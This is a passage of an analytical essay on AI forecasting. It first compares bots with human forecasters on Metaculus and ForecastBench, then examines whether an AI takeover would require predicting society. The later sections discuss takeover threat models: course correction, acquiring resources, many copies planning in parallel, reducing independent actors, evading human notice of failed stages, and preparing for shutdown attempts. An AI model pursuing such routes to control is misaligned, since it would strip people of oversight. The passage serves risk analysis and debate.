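Comparing AI with human forecasters is also getting harder. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. (De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.) People who can consult the AI they are competing against might match it for years, even if both were far from the limit of how accurate forecasts can be.

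### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus has run the most direct tests, comparing bots with its "Pro Forecasters", people with excellent records on the site. The bots are programs that get language models to search the news, think about a question and give a probability. In the spring 2026 contest, ten Pros and ten bots answered the same 99 questions (Wilson 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). Questions in the wider tournament included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

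The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, so they worked partly as a team. The bots could not see what the Pros had said. Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on other questions, because picking those that did best on the 99 would have favoured lucky ones. It then combined each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and scored each question as

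100 × ln(b/h)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what happened and h is the probability that the humans gave to it. Zero means that both sides did equally well, and a negative score means that the humans did better. The last column below translates each average score into probabilities. It shows what the bots would have given to an event that happened if the Pros had given it 60%.

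| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 60% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. If the bots and the Pros were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 93% of such contests. The bots' improvement between spring and summer was also too small to distinguish from luck, so these results can't show whether the bots are still gaining on the Pros or have levelled off.

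Nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, because the weak bots made its forecasts worse.

Part of the progress seems to come from better software around the language models. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search the news, give a model the same standard prompt five times and combine the answers. At least one of these bots had reached the top ten in every earlier tournament, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173. The winner ran several research tools at once and combined forecasts from repeated runs.

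### Luck in a contest of fifty questions

Metaculus also runs a forecasting cup three times a year, with about fifty questions, that anyone can enter, including bots. A bot from the company Mantic came fourth in the cup that ended in January 2026, and one from Preseen came third in the spring cup. On 20 August, with the summer cup still under way, de Neufville found a bot called laertes in first place and bots in five of the top ten places. The autumn cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

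The cups use a peer score, which compares each forecaster with all the others on the same question. This adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but doesn't remove luck. Suppose each of fifty unrelated events has a 70% chance of happening. Dana correctly says 70% every time, and Eli says 60%. By the formula above, Dana gains 15 points on Eli whenever an event happens and loses 29 whenever it doesn't, for an average gain of about 2.2 points a question. That is a bigger advantage than the Pros had over the bots in spring 2026. Yet Dana finishes ahead only if at least 33 of the fifty events happen, so Eli has a 22% chance of winning. With 500 questions, Eli's chance would fall to about 1%.

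A single confident mistake can also decide the result of a season. If a forecaster gives 1% to something that happens and a rival gives it 10%, the forecaster loses 230 points to the rival, or 4.6 points a question over fifty questions. Questions can also be related, so that one surprise in a war or an election settles several at once. Fifty such questions provide less evidence than fifty unrelated ones.

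The winner of a cup with hundreds of entrants will usually be both very good and lucky. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, when one of Preseen's bots was fortieth. De Neufville compares the cups to exhibition matches for this sort of reason. The cups show that the best bots belong among the best human forecasters, but not whether the bots or the humans are better.

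### ForecastBench and the frozen superforecasters

ForecastBench, a test Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses far more questions. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, points out that models can't have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them when the models forecast. Computers generate half of the questions from databases, for example by asking whether a share price or a count of violent incidents will be higher on a given date. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

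The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters ahead of the best AI by 0.017 Brier points. It projected from the trend that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026 the institute's later update, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that several systems had probably caught up already. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. On the questions from markets, Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

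However, the superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the newest models answered none of the same questions. The institute therefore had to adjust both sets of scores for the difficulty of the questions, and it acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gave this point more weight. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but several of its objections are sound. The superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments had shown that teams do better. Beating their median is therefore weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who had teams in mind. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's finding that the Pros had won every season by a large margin, but the 2026 seasons no longer support that.

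A more awkward problem is that ForecastBench shows its entrants the current market price along with the question. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, so it was in effect copying them. Dominus (2026) checked all 527 entrants as of 11 August. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of entrants tested. The Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest. A tie between them on these questions may mean only that both stayed near the price. The contests between Pros and bots are better evidence on this point because the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

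Good Judgment also described a test in which the Financial Times compared an AI's forecasts of US central bank decisions with market prices. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations often cited market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, Good Judgment's superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was sometimes below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score on a single event by less than 0.01. If the bank had left rates alone, they would have received the worst possible score.

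The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. There is good evidence that AI forecasters equal top human performance. Some bots have also beaten some people, but no bot team has yet beaten the Metaculus Pros over a season. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore still stands, although within about a year AI had reached the level at which they expected it to stop.

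### How much room is left

We can show that there is at least a little room above the present level. If two forecasters state probabilities a and b, the squared error of their average is the mean of their two squared errors minus

((a − b)/2)²

When two equally accurate forecasters disagree, the average of their forecasts is more accurate than either, so neither can have reached the limit of possible accuracy. The Pros and the bots were about equally accurate in 2026, and they disagreed. But if their forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points, averaging them would improve the Brier score by only 0.0025.

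Some forecasts also contain errors that we could correct. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A forecaster who knows the direction of such a bias can adjust for it.

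The best evidence that forecasts have little room left to improve comes from an older study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), which compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models. For American football, their model used only which team was at home and how many games each team had won and lost. For films' box-office takings, it used the number of screens and how often people had searched for the film online. The markets could draw on everything that thousands of bettors knew about injuries, weather, reviews and gossip, but their typical error was only about 3% smaller than the model's for football and 6% smaller for films. Reeves suggests that most of the remaining error may have come from things that were impossible to predict.

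Alexander replied in August 2026 in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a misleading example, because leagues work hard to make it unpredictable. Salary caps and draft rules keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch a game whose result they already knew. The market's extra gain was also half as large as the gain from learning the two teams' records, which makes it look less trivial. For films, the simple model could already distinguish an obscure release on three screens from a blockbuster on ten thousand, and contrasts like that account for most of the differences in takings.

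Goel and colleagues had anticipated the point about even matches and repeated the test using only games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The leading market's error was still only about 4% below the simple model's. Alexander wasn't persuaded, because forecasters do much better on politics. Compared with always predicting 50%, the football markets improved the Brier score by about 0.04, while the Metaculus Pros, whose questions are mostly geopolitical, improved it by about 0.13.

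That comparison shows that the political questions were easier than the football ones, so the football figures don't apply directly to politics. It doesn't show how much further forecasts could improve, because the Pros' score would be about 0.12 and we don't know how much of that error is irreducible. Some of their improvement also takes little skill. About 67% of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament turned out "no", so someone who answered 33% to every one without reading any of them would score 0.22. That accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.13 improvement.

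Alexander also suggests that the room for improvement may vary enormously between questions. Whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 looks very uncertain to us, but someone who fully understood AI and economics might find it nearly settled. Our uncertainty may come more from calculations we haven't done than from facts we don't have. That could be true of what AI will be able to do and what it will cost, but it is less convincing for whether voters and governments will allow it, as the different fates of nuclear power in France and Italy suggest.

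### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander tried to estimate how well an ideal AI could forecast, using a scale on which an average person scores 0, the Metaculus Pros 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He put the best human team working in ideal conditions, a group called Samotsvety, at 40 to 50. He then made three guesses by analogy, which he calls anchors:

| How far the ideal AI exceeds the best people | Its score | Its forecast when the market says 50% |
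|---|---|---|
| As far as the markets exceeded the simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| As far as Samotsvety exceeds ordinary professional forecasters | 65 | 56% |
| As far as chess programs exceed human champions | 85 | 62% |

The last column gives the ideal AI's average forecast for events that do happen. An average of 62% leaves much in doubt, but it can still be useful. Suppose the market says 50% for a large number of events, half of which happen. A calibrated forecaster could average 62% on those that happen by sorting all the events into two groups, one with about a 75% chance and the other with about 25%. An average of 54% corresponds to groups at about 64% and 36%. The market's Brier score on these questions is 0.25, and the ideal AI's would be between 0.19 and 0.23. A firm deciding whether to build a factory would pay to know which group its licence belonged to, though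 it could still lose money on the factory.

These anchors are very weak. The next advance in forecasting need not be as large as an earlier one, so the range from 54% to 62% reflects Alexander's choice of analogies and isn't a confidence interval. He guessed some of the scores on his scale or had AI help him calculate them. The second anchor relies on a score of 50 for Samotsvety, which is based on results the team chose to publish. A reviewer thought 40 was more realistic, which would lower the ideal AI's score from 65 to 45 under the same calculation.

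A deeper problem with the chess anchor is that it can't show how much of a forecaster's error comes from insufficient calculation. Chess programs can now beat champions after giving up the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three and converts into forecasting skill. But chess has no hidden information and no accidents, so champions fall short of perfect play only because they don't calculate well enough.

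Alexander himself says the true figure could be quite different, and he gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters. De Neufville gives a more concrete reason to expect some progress. Bots drew level with the professionals even though they still fail to open some web pages that people can read, misapply the rules of probability and miss connections that other forecasters would make. An AI without those faults would presumably forecast better, but nobody knows by how much. Bots also do in half an hour research that would take de Neufville a week, and for one question Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

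### What the contests leave out

Contest organisers need results, so most questions resolve within a few months and records for longer periods are scarce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts had made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, though three years is a short period for risks like these.

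The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, has collected some of the few older records. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that experts' accuracy in an earlier study fell towards chance as their forecasts approached five years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead, on slow-moving subjects where forecasters had a better chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change, so how fast accuracy fades depends on the subject. AI forecasters have no comparable record, and a bot's success at predicting next quarter's car deliveries is little evidence of how accurate its forecasts for 2050 will be.

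The contests also supply the questions, so their leaderboards don't measure how well forecasters notice risks that nobody has asked about. Somebody has to think of a coronavirus pandemic before anyone can forecast one, and Alexander argues that better forecasters might be most valuable for noticing such risks. Organisers also prefer questions with clear answers, and Metaculus cancelled 30 of the 327 in its spring tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this preference pushes question writers towards narrow definitions. One Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity" depended on exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95% chance by 2040, but passing such exams reveals little about whether AI could replace a physicist.

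Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. This requires a separate forecast for each possible result, and contests can score only the forecast for the result that occurs. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the main open problems for AI forecasting.

Contest forecasts also rarely affect the outcomes they predict. A bot's forecast of Tesla's deliveries, for example, doesn't change how many cars Tesla delivers. If ministers and banks began to act on the same bots' advice, many more of the forecasts would affect their own outcomes, and the bots might not be as accurate as they were in the contests.

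### Why a trading edge shrinks

Traders see this effect directly, because acting on a price forecast moves the price. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if the minister grants the chip licence costs 50 cents, and an AI correctly works out that the chance is 60%. The first trader to use the AI expects to make 10 cents on each contract, although every purchase pushes the price up a little. Once rivals have the same AI, they all try to buy at once, and the price jumps to about 60 cents before any of them can buy much, so the forecast no longer earns anything even though it is as accurate as before.

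A founder of an AI forecasting company said in 2026 that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He didn't expect to repeat this, because the system had already taken most of the easy profits and people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest.

Large trading profits may show only that a forecaster traded before others did. As more bots trade, market prices come to reflect the bots' forecasts. Beating the price then becomes harder even for an AI that keeps improving, so disappearing profits don't show that AI has reached the limit of what anyone can predict. Anyone who can look up the price gets much of the benefit of those forecasts without having to make their own.

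Traders can keep an edge for longer if competitors can't obtain the data or the system behind it. Outside trading, many forecasts keep their value when others have them too. A hospital that can predict next week's admissions is no worse off when another hospital learns to do the same.

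## Whether a takeover would require predicting society

A forecasting edge that disappears once rivals have the same system would be a weak basis for taking over the world. Some writers go further and argue that no AI could predict society well enough to take it over. Their argument has four steps:

1. To gain control against people's will, an AI would have to carry out a long plan.
2. A long plan works only if the planner can accurately predict how many people, firms and governments will react to it and to each other.
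3. No intelligence can make such predictions.
4. So even an AI far more intelligent than people would have little advantage over them in a struggle for control.

The argument is right that nobody can predict the exact path of events over many years. It is much weaker in assuming that a takeover needs a long plan and that a long plan needs accurate predictions.

### Engineers and chief executives

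The most developed version comes from two computer scientists, Barak and Edelman, in a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. Meeting a short-term goal produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a program that must pass certain tests. A long-term goal, such as increasing a company's value over ten years or taking over the world, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has tried it.

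Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at many kinds of short-term work, and they accept for the sake of argument that somebody will build an AI with long-term goals. But this AI would have to compete with people using powerful short-term AI. It could win only if its long-term goals made it much more powerful than those tools in several important fields. They doubt that it would have this advantage, because they think extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. An elaborate weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb does, but its advantage shrinks for forecasts further ahead.

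They compare two imaginary firms. In one, a human chief executive takes advice from AI, which suggests decisions and explains how each would improve something measurable, such as market share. The other firm is all AI, and its chief executive follows a long-term strategy that no human can check, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen for reasons only an enormous tree of possible moves could explain. Barak and Edelman think the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to bring much benefit, and that few company boards would trust them.

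As evidence that long-term work depends less on raw intelligence, they cite a study by Dal Bó and colleagues that compared Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests across occupations. The average man scores 5, and about two-thirds score between 3 and 7.

| Occupation | Average score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
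| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman class the work of chief executives and politicians as longer-term. These leaders score lower than the professionals but earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to running a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

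The table gives this argument only weak support. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, and heads of the largest firms score almost the same as lawyers and judges. Running a firm of 250 people presumably involves longer plans and more people than running a firm of 15, so this pattern counts against the argument. AI Impacts also suggests that firms may accept a lower score in exchange for qualities such as charisma. In that case, intelligence could still be useful to a chief executive, and an AI might not have to make that tradeoff.

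Another problem with the comparison between the two firms is that it gives the AI chief executive the style of management that works worst when events are unpredictable. An AI could instead run a firm much as a good human does, by watching sales and competitors and changing course every week, but faster and with attention to every department at once. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a different doubt among business strategy researchers, who argue that AI extrapolates from what people have already chosen to measure, and so misses the turning points that call for a new way of seeing a market. That limit would apply only to an AI that could not form new theories.

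### Can an AI make itself a better forecaster?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, attacks the idea that an AI could rapidly become superintelligent by rewriting itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described this process with a simple equation:

growth in intelligence = effort to improve it / resistance to improvement

If a smarter system can put in more effort and the resistance to improvement stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if the resistance rises in proportion to intelligence, because the system makes the easy improvements first, intelligence ends up growing linearly.

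Benthall argues that resistance would be high for prediction, which a system needs for almost everything else. In Benthall's model, a forecaster starts with some beliefs and updates them on data by the rules of probability. There are four ways to improve:

- Calculate the updates more accurately. Nobody can do better than a perfect calculation.
- Calculate faster. The hardware sets a limit.
- Start with better beliefs. Without data, the forecaster has no intelligent way to choose them.
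- Get better data. This requires contact with the world, so thinking alone isn't enough.

A system that only rewrote its own code would therefore run out of improvements to make. Benthall says this is "not a decisive argument" against a rapid rise in intelligence, and suggests people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and storage.

The limits are real, but the model doesn't show how close people are to them. Chess programs can't exceed perfect play either, but they still beat every human. An AI might also improve by obtaining hardware and data, not only by rewriting its code. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, points out that a great deal of data about people is already online. An AI could test its understanding of people on recorded conversations instead of waiting for new ones, much as chess students improve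 by guessing each move of a published game before looking at it.

Sotala also mentions a forecasting tournament in which the best entrants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. This is evidence that skill still matters as the horizon grows, at least within the first year.

### Following a plan and correcting course

Some stories about AI do depend on impossible foresight. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a chain of events that is too complicated for any human to follow and ends in everyone's death. Chaos makes such a plan absurd, because the AI would have to foresee every step. AI Impacts adds that few people's worries about AI depend on this story.

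Sotala agrees that no AI could make a plan for conquering the world that allows for every possibility. A strong chess player can't work out a whole game before the first move either, but wins by responding better than the opponent to each position as it comes up.

Suppose any error in a planner's forecast grows fivefold at every step, as in the pinball example. The planner can measure the situation from time to time and correct its course, which reduces the error to the size of the measurement error. The table shows how large the error gets between corrections.

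| Steps between corrections | Largest error, in multiples of the measurement error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |

Following a fixed plan for ten steps would require almost unlimited precision, but someone who corrects the plan at every step needs to predict only one step ahead. Central banks work roughly like this. They can't forecast the economy ten years ahead, but they can check inflation every few weeks and change interest rates.

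Speed also matters when an actor can correct its errors. An error that grows fivefold in a week grows only about 1.26-fold in a day, so an actor that corrects daily has less to fix each time than one that corrects weekly. A fast actor might therefore control something that a slower one couldn't, even if both were equally good at forecasting.

### A small edge in a contest

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) argues that machines with vastly more computing power than people may plan only slightly better. In one of its tests, a chess program analysed 100 half-finished games. Once the program was examining more than about half a million positions, doubling that number changed its choice of move only about 5% of the time.

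However, the same paper notes that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games. A trader whose program predicts five seconds further ahead than everyone else's can dominate a market. A competitor only needs to be better than the opponent, even if both are far from perfect or the best possible player is only slightly better than either.

Small edges can also accumulate. Imagine two players who bet one chip at a time until one of them has all 200 chips.

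| Chips at the start | Chance of winning them all with even bets | Chance with a 51% chance of winning each bet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 98% |
| 10 | 5% | 33% |

If two players start with the same number of chips, the one with an edge of one percentage point will almost certainly win, though the game takes about 4,800 bets on average. A player who starts with only ten chips will usually lose despite having that edge.

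Starting with little would put an AI at a disadvantage. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness also help people gain power, and that an AI might begin with few of these. Societies also differ from betting games in that people can stop playing, change the rules or unite against whoever is winning.

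Uncertainty can increase a superintelligence's advantage over ordinary agents. In simulations from *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), agents search for actions that work. A superintelligent agent is only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one when the search is easy, but 7.5 times as fast when it is much noisier, because the ordinary agent wastes time on ideas that lead nowhere. The superintelligent agent takes 12 steps in the easy search and 13 in the noisy one. The paper uses this result to argue against a very fast takeoff, since the uncertainty that makes intelligence useful also limits what it can achieve. But in a race between the two agents, the noisier search would favour the superintelligent one.

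### Needing fewer predictions

A planner can also choose actions that will be useful however things turn out. Suppose a firm doesn't know whether the minister will license the new chip. A factory that can make only that chip would be wasted if the minister refuses, but cash, skilled staff and a reliable power supply would help either way. Bostrom argued that some aims, such as acquiring resources, would be useful to agents with many different final goals, in many different situations. An AI that pursued these aims wouldn't have to know which situation it would face.

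Many copies of an AI could prepare for many possibilities at once. If a competitor might respond in a thousand ways, a thousand copies could each plan for one, and nobody would have to predict which the competitor would choose. How much this would help depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total. Grace suggests that AI systems probably couldn't take over the world if together they were only slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations.

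An actor seeking control may also be able to simplify the situation by reducing the number of independent decisions it has to predict. Ten independent actors with two options each can produce 1,024 combinations of choices, while three can produce only eight. The number of independent decisions falls when firms merge, states form an alliance or many buyers come to depend on one supplier. MacIntyre argued that no organisation could make a whole society predictable, but an actor seeking control might need to do this only for the few others able to stop it.

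The double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, is a physical parallel. It can swing chaotically, but the LessWrong post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that vibrating it fast enough forces it into a steady upright position. Controlling it this way doesn't require predicting how it would otherwise have swung.

### What correction requires

Some decisions are slow to correct, and some can't be corrected much at all. An agent can change a price in seconds, but a factory takes years to build, and an unfinished one may be worthless. A planner who learns about problems too late, or can't act on them quickly, is in the same position as one following a fixed plan.

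Relying on correction also means making mistakes, which other people may notice. Suppose a takeover attempt has ten stages, each with an 80% chance of working on any one try.

| What happens after a first failure at a stage | Chance of completing all ten stages |
|---|---|
| The attempt ends | 11% |
| Opponents notice half the time and stop the attempt; otherwise the AI gets one more try | 28% |
| The AI always gets one more try | 66% |

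The AI predicts equally well in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from how people respond to failure. Unpredictability protects them if it causes failures that they notice and act on, but much less if they ignore the failures or can't agree on a response.

Some people argue that humanity would have several such chances to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is sceptical about chances that come only after a superintelligence exists, because the superintelligence would expect people to try to shut it down and would prepare for that. It could expect this without a detailed model of society and still not know when or how people would resist. Preparing for every form of resistance might be difficult.

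The people resisting would also use AI to adapt. Barak and Edelman expect AI with short-term goals to help people build software with mathematical proofs of its security, which would protect against both human and AI attackers. Grace points out that the standard for human ability keeps rising as people get better tools. An AI artist in 2022 would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist using the image generators of 2022. Brilliant AI prosecutors might likewise face equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, leaving each side's chances in court roughly unchanged.

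Barak and Edelman note that in chess, teams of humans and programs consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. There has apparently been no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared in 2017, presumably because the human would no longer contribute anything. Real conflicts are less orderly than chess, so people may contribute for longer. Still, Grace expects AI agents to have an advantage over people with tools when a situation changes quickly, which is also when frequent correction is most useful.

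### Cortés in Mexico

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a useful test of whether conquerors need to predict their opponents. In an essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo uses it as one of several examples of a small force defeating a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men and knew very little about the empire of several million people he set out to conquer. He needed two interpreters to talk to its people. Malinche translated Nahuatl, the empire's language, into Maya, and the other interpreter translated Maya into Spanish.

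By November Cortés was in Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Mexica, often called the Aztecs. According to Kokotajlo, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule through him. Then a Spanish force twice the size of his own arrived to arrest him, because his expedition was illegal. He marched to the coast, defeated the Spanish force and added the survivors to his army.

While Cortés was away, his men massacred people at a religious festival, and war broke out in the capital. Fitch (2004) reports in *some interpretive ideas*, a teaching resource on the conquest, that Cortés lost two-thirds of his men when he fled the city on 30 June 1520. He took refuge with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica. The following May he returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The city fell after an eleven-week siege.

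The conquest would have ended on the night Cortés fled if it had depended on a fixed plan. In Kokotajlo's account, the Spaniards won because they had somewhat better technology and a talent for diplomacy, and learned what they needed as they went along. They were also lucky that smallpox spread through the region during the war. Some readers of the essay thought the disease explained much more of the Spanish success, but Kokotajlo replied that it also killed Cortés's allies.

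The historian Matthew Restall gives a very different account in his 2018 book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, as described in Cañizares-Esguerra's review of the same name. Restall argues that Cortés was a mediocre leader who never controlled events. In his account, the Tlaxcalans chose the route to the capital and planned a massacre in the city of Cholula on the way, no one controlled Moctezuma, and the final siege was mostly a war between local factions.

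Both accounts are evidence against the claim that a conqueror must predict the society it conquers, but they have different implications for AI. If Kokotajlo is right, a newcomer with a modest advantage can win by learning faster than its opponents. Restall's view is that the Spaniards' skill mattered less than the willingness of local rivals to use them against each other. The Tlaxcalans knew the region far better than the Spaniards and destroyed their own enemy, but the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

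We can't tell from a single conquest how often such attempts succeed, and the Mexica had much less warning than people have about AI. Fitch notes that even after this victory, the Spaniards needed the rest of the century to conquer what is now Mexico.

### Losing control without a plan

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this could happen if machines outcompeted people in almost every role, including decision-making. Companies that replaced people with AI would grow richer and could use their wealth to push governments and public opinion towards more replacement. A government that got most of its money from taxing AI profits would depend less on its citizens' work and might have less reason to listen to them.

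If one of the two chip firms let an AI set its prices and choose its suppliers, and started to win customers, the other firm would have to do the same or lose money. Soon both firms would be changing their plans too quickly for any human manager to follow, and people could check one firm's AI only by using another AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process across the whole economy, in which managers hand over decisions because refusing would put their firms at an immediate disadvantage.

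This scenario doesn't require anyone to predict society, so the limits of prediction wouldn't prevent it. The AI systems also don't need long-term goals. The short-term AI that Barak and Edelman consider much safer could be enough if firms and governments used it for almost every decision. Their argument covers only an AI that seizes control for its own purposes.

A gradual loss of influence is less clearly a takeover, because people would have agreed to most of the individual steps, even if they never wanted the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome, in which people might remain numerous and prosperous. This outcome requires that people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lose any realistic way to regain it.

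The slow version also gives people more time to respond. Grace suggests that governments could subsidise human involvement or put AI systems at a disadvantage in the economy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. A financial crisis, a war or a change in the law could prove that assumption wrong. Depending on AI also doesn't necessarily mean losing control of it. People already depend on electricity grids that they can't switch off without enormous harm, and they still decide how to run them.

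## What forecasts of AI takeover can claim

Even if an AI could take control without predicting society, people might be unable to forecast whether one will. Forecasters have mostly either argued that the outcome is predictable although the path isn't, written detailed scenarios, or estimated probabilities.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone. They compare such a system to the chess program Stockfish in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website. A weaker player can't predict Stockfish's moves, as Vinge's principle implies, but can easily predict that Stockfish will win.

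Chess ratings show how confident that prediction can be. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The best chess programs are rated about 800 points above the best people, though this is an estimate because the two groups seldom play each other. We can predict that a program will beat a person because we know the program's goal, nobody can change the rules, there is only one opponent, and we have a long record of games. Each of these conditions is open to dispute in the case of a superintelligence.

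Stockfish tries to checkmate its opponent because its programmers chose that goal, but nobody knows what a future superintelligence would want. The comparison with chess supports only the claim that it would get what it wanted, which might be for people to stay in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals with current training methods, and that most possible goals would lead an AI to take resources people need. Bostrom's point that resources help with many different goals supports their argument. But training doesn't pick goals at random from all possible goals, and an AI could want resources while accepting limits on how it gets them.

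People could cut the power to a data centre or outlaw it, whereas a losing chess player can't unplug the opponent or add a second queen. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that open-ended rules favour the smarter side, because it will find moves the other side didn't know were possible. That seems right for areas people understand poorly, such as persuasion. Accidents, however, reduce the smarter side's advantage. If a coin toss decided one chess game in five, a player with an expected score of 0.99 would see it fall to 0.89.

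Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas a superintelligence might start with very little and face billions of people and other AI systems nearly as capable. Nobody can confidently predict the winner of a match between two equally strong chess programs, so if those other systems defended people, the gap in ability between AI and humans would matter much less. But they might join the stronger side, as the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés, or no other system might be capable enough to resist.

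Finally, a rating summarises past games, and no superintelligence has ever competed against a society. AI has overtaken people in chess, Go and much of mathematics, which is good evidence that human ability is not a ceiling, but success is clearly defined in all of these. If a superintelligence is by definition better than people at strategy and persuasion, the gap in skill is guaranteed, but it is still uncertain whether anyone will build a system that fits the definition.

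The chess argument therefore covers only one factor in the chance of a takeover. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, a 30% chance that its goals then conflict with human control, and a 99% chance that it wins the resulting contest. The chance of a takeover is then about 24%. Lowering the 99% to 70% gives about 17%, but lowering the 30% to 3% gives about 2%, so two people who both accept the chess argument can still differ tenfold in their estimates.

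### AI 2027

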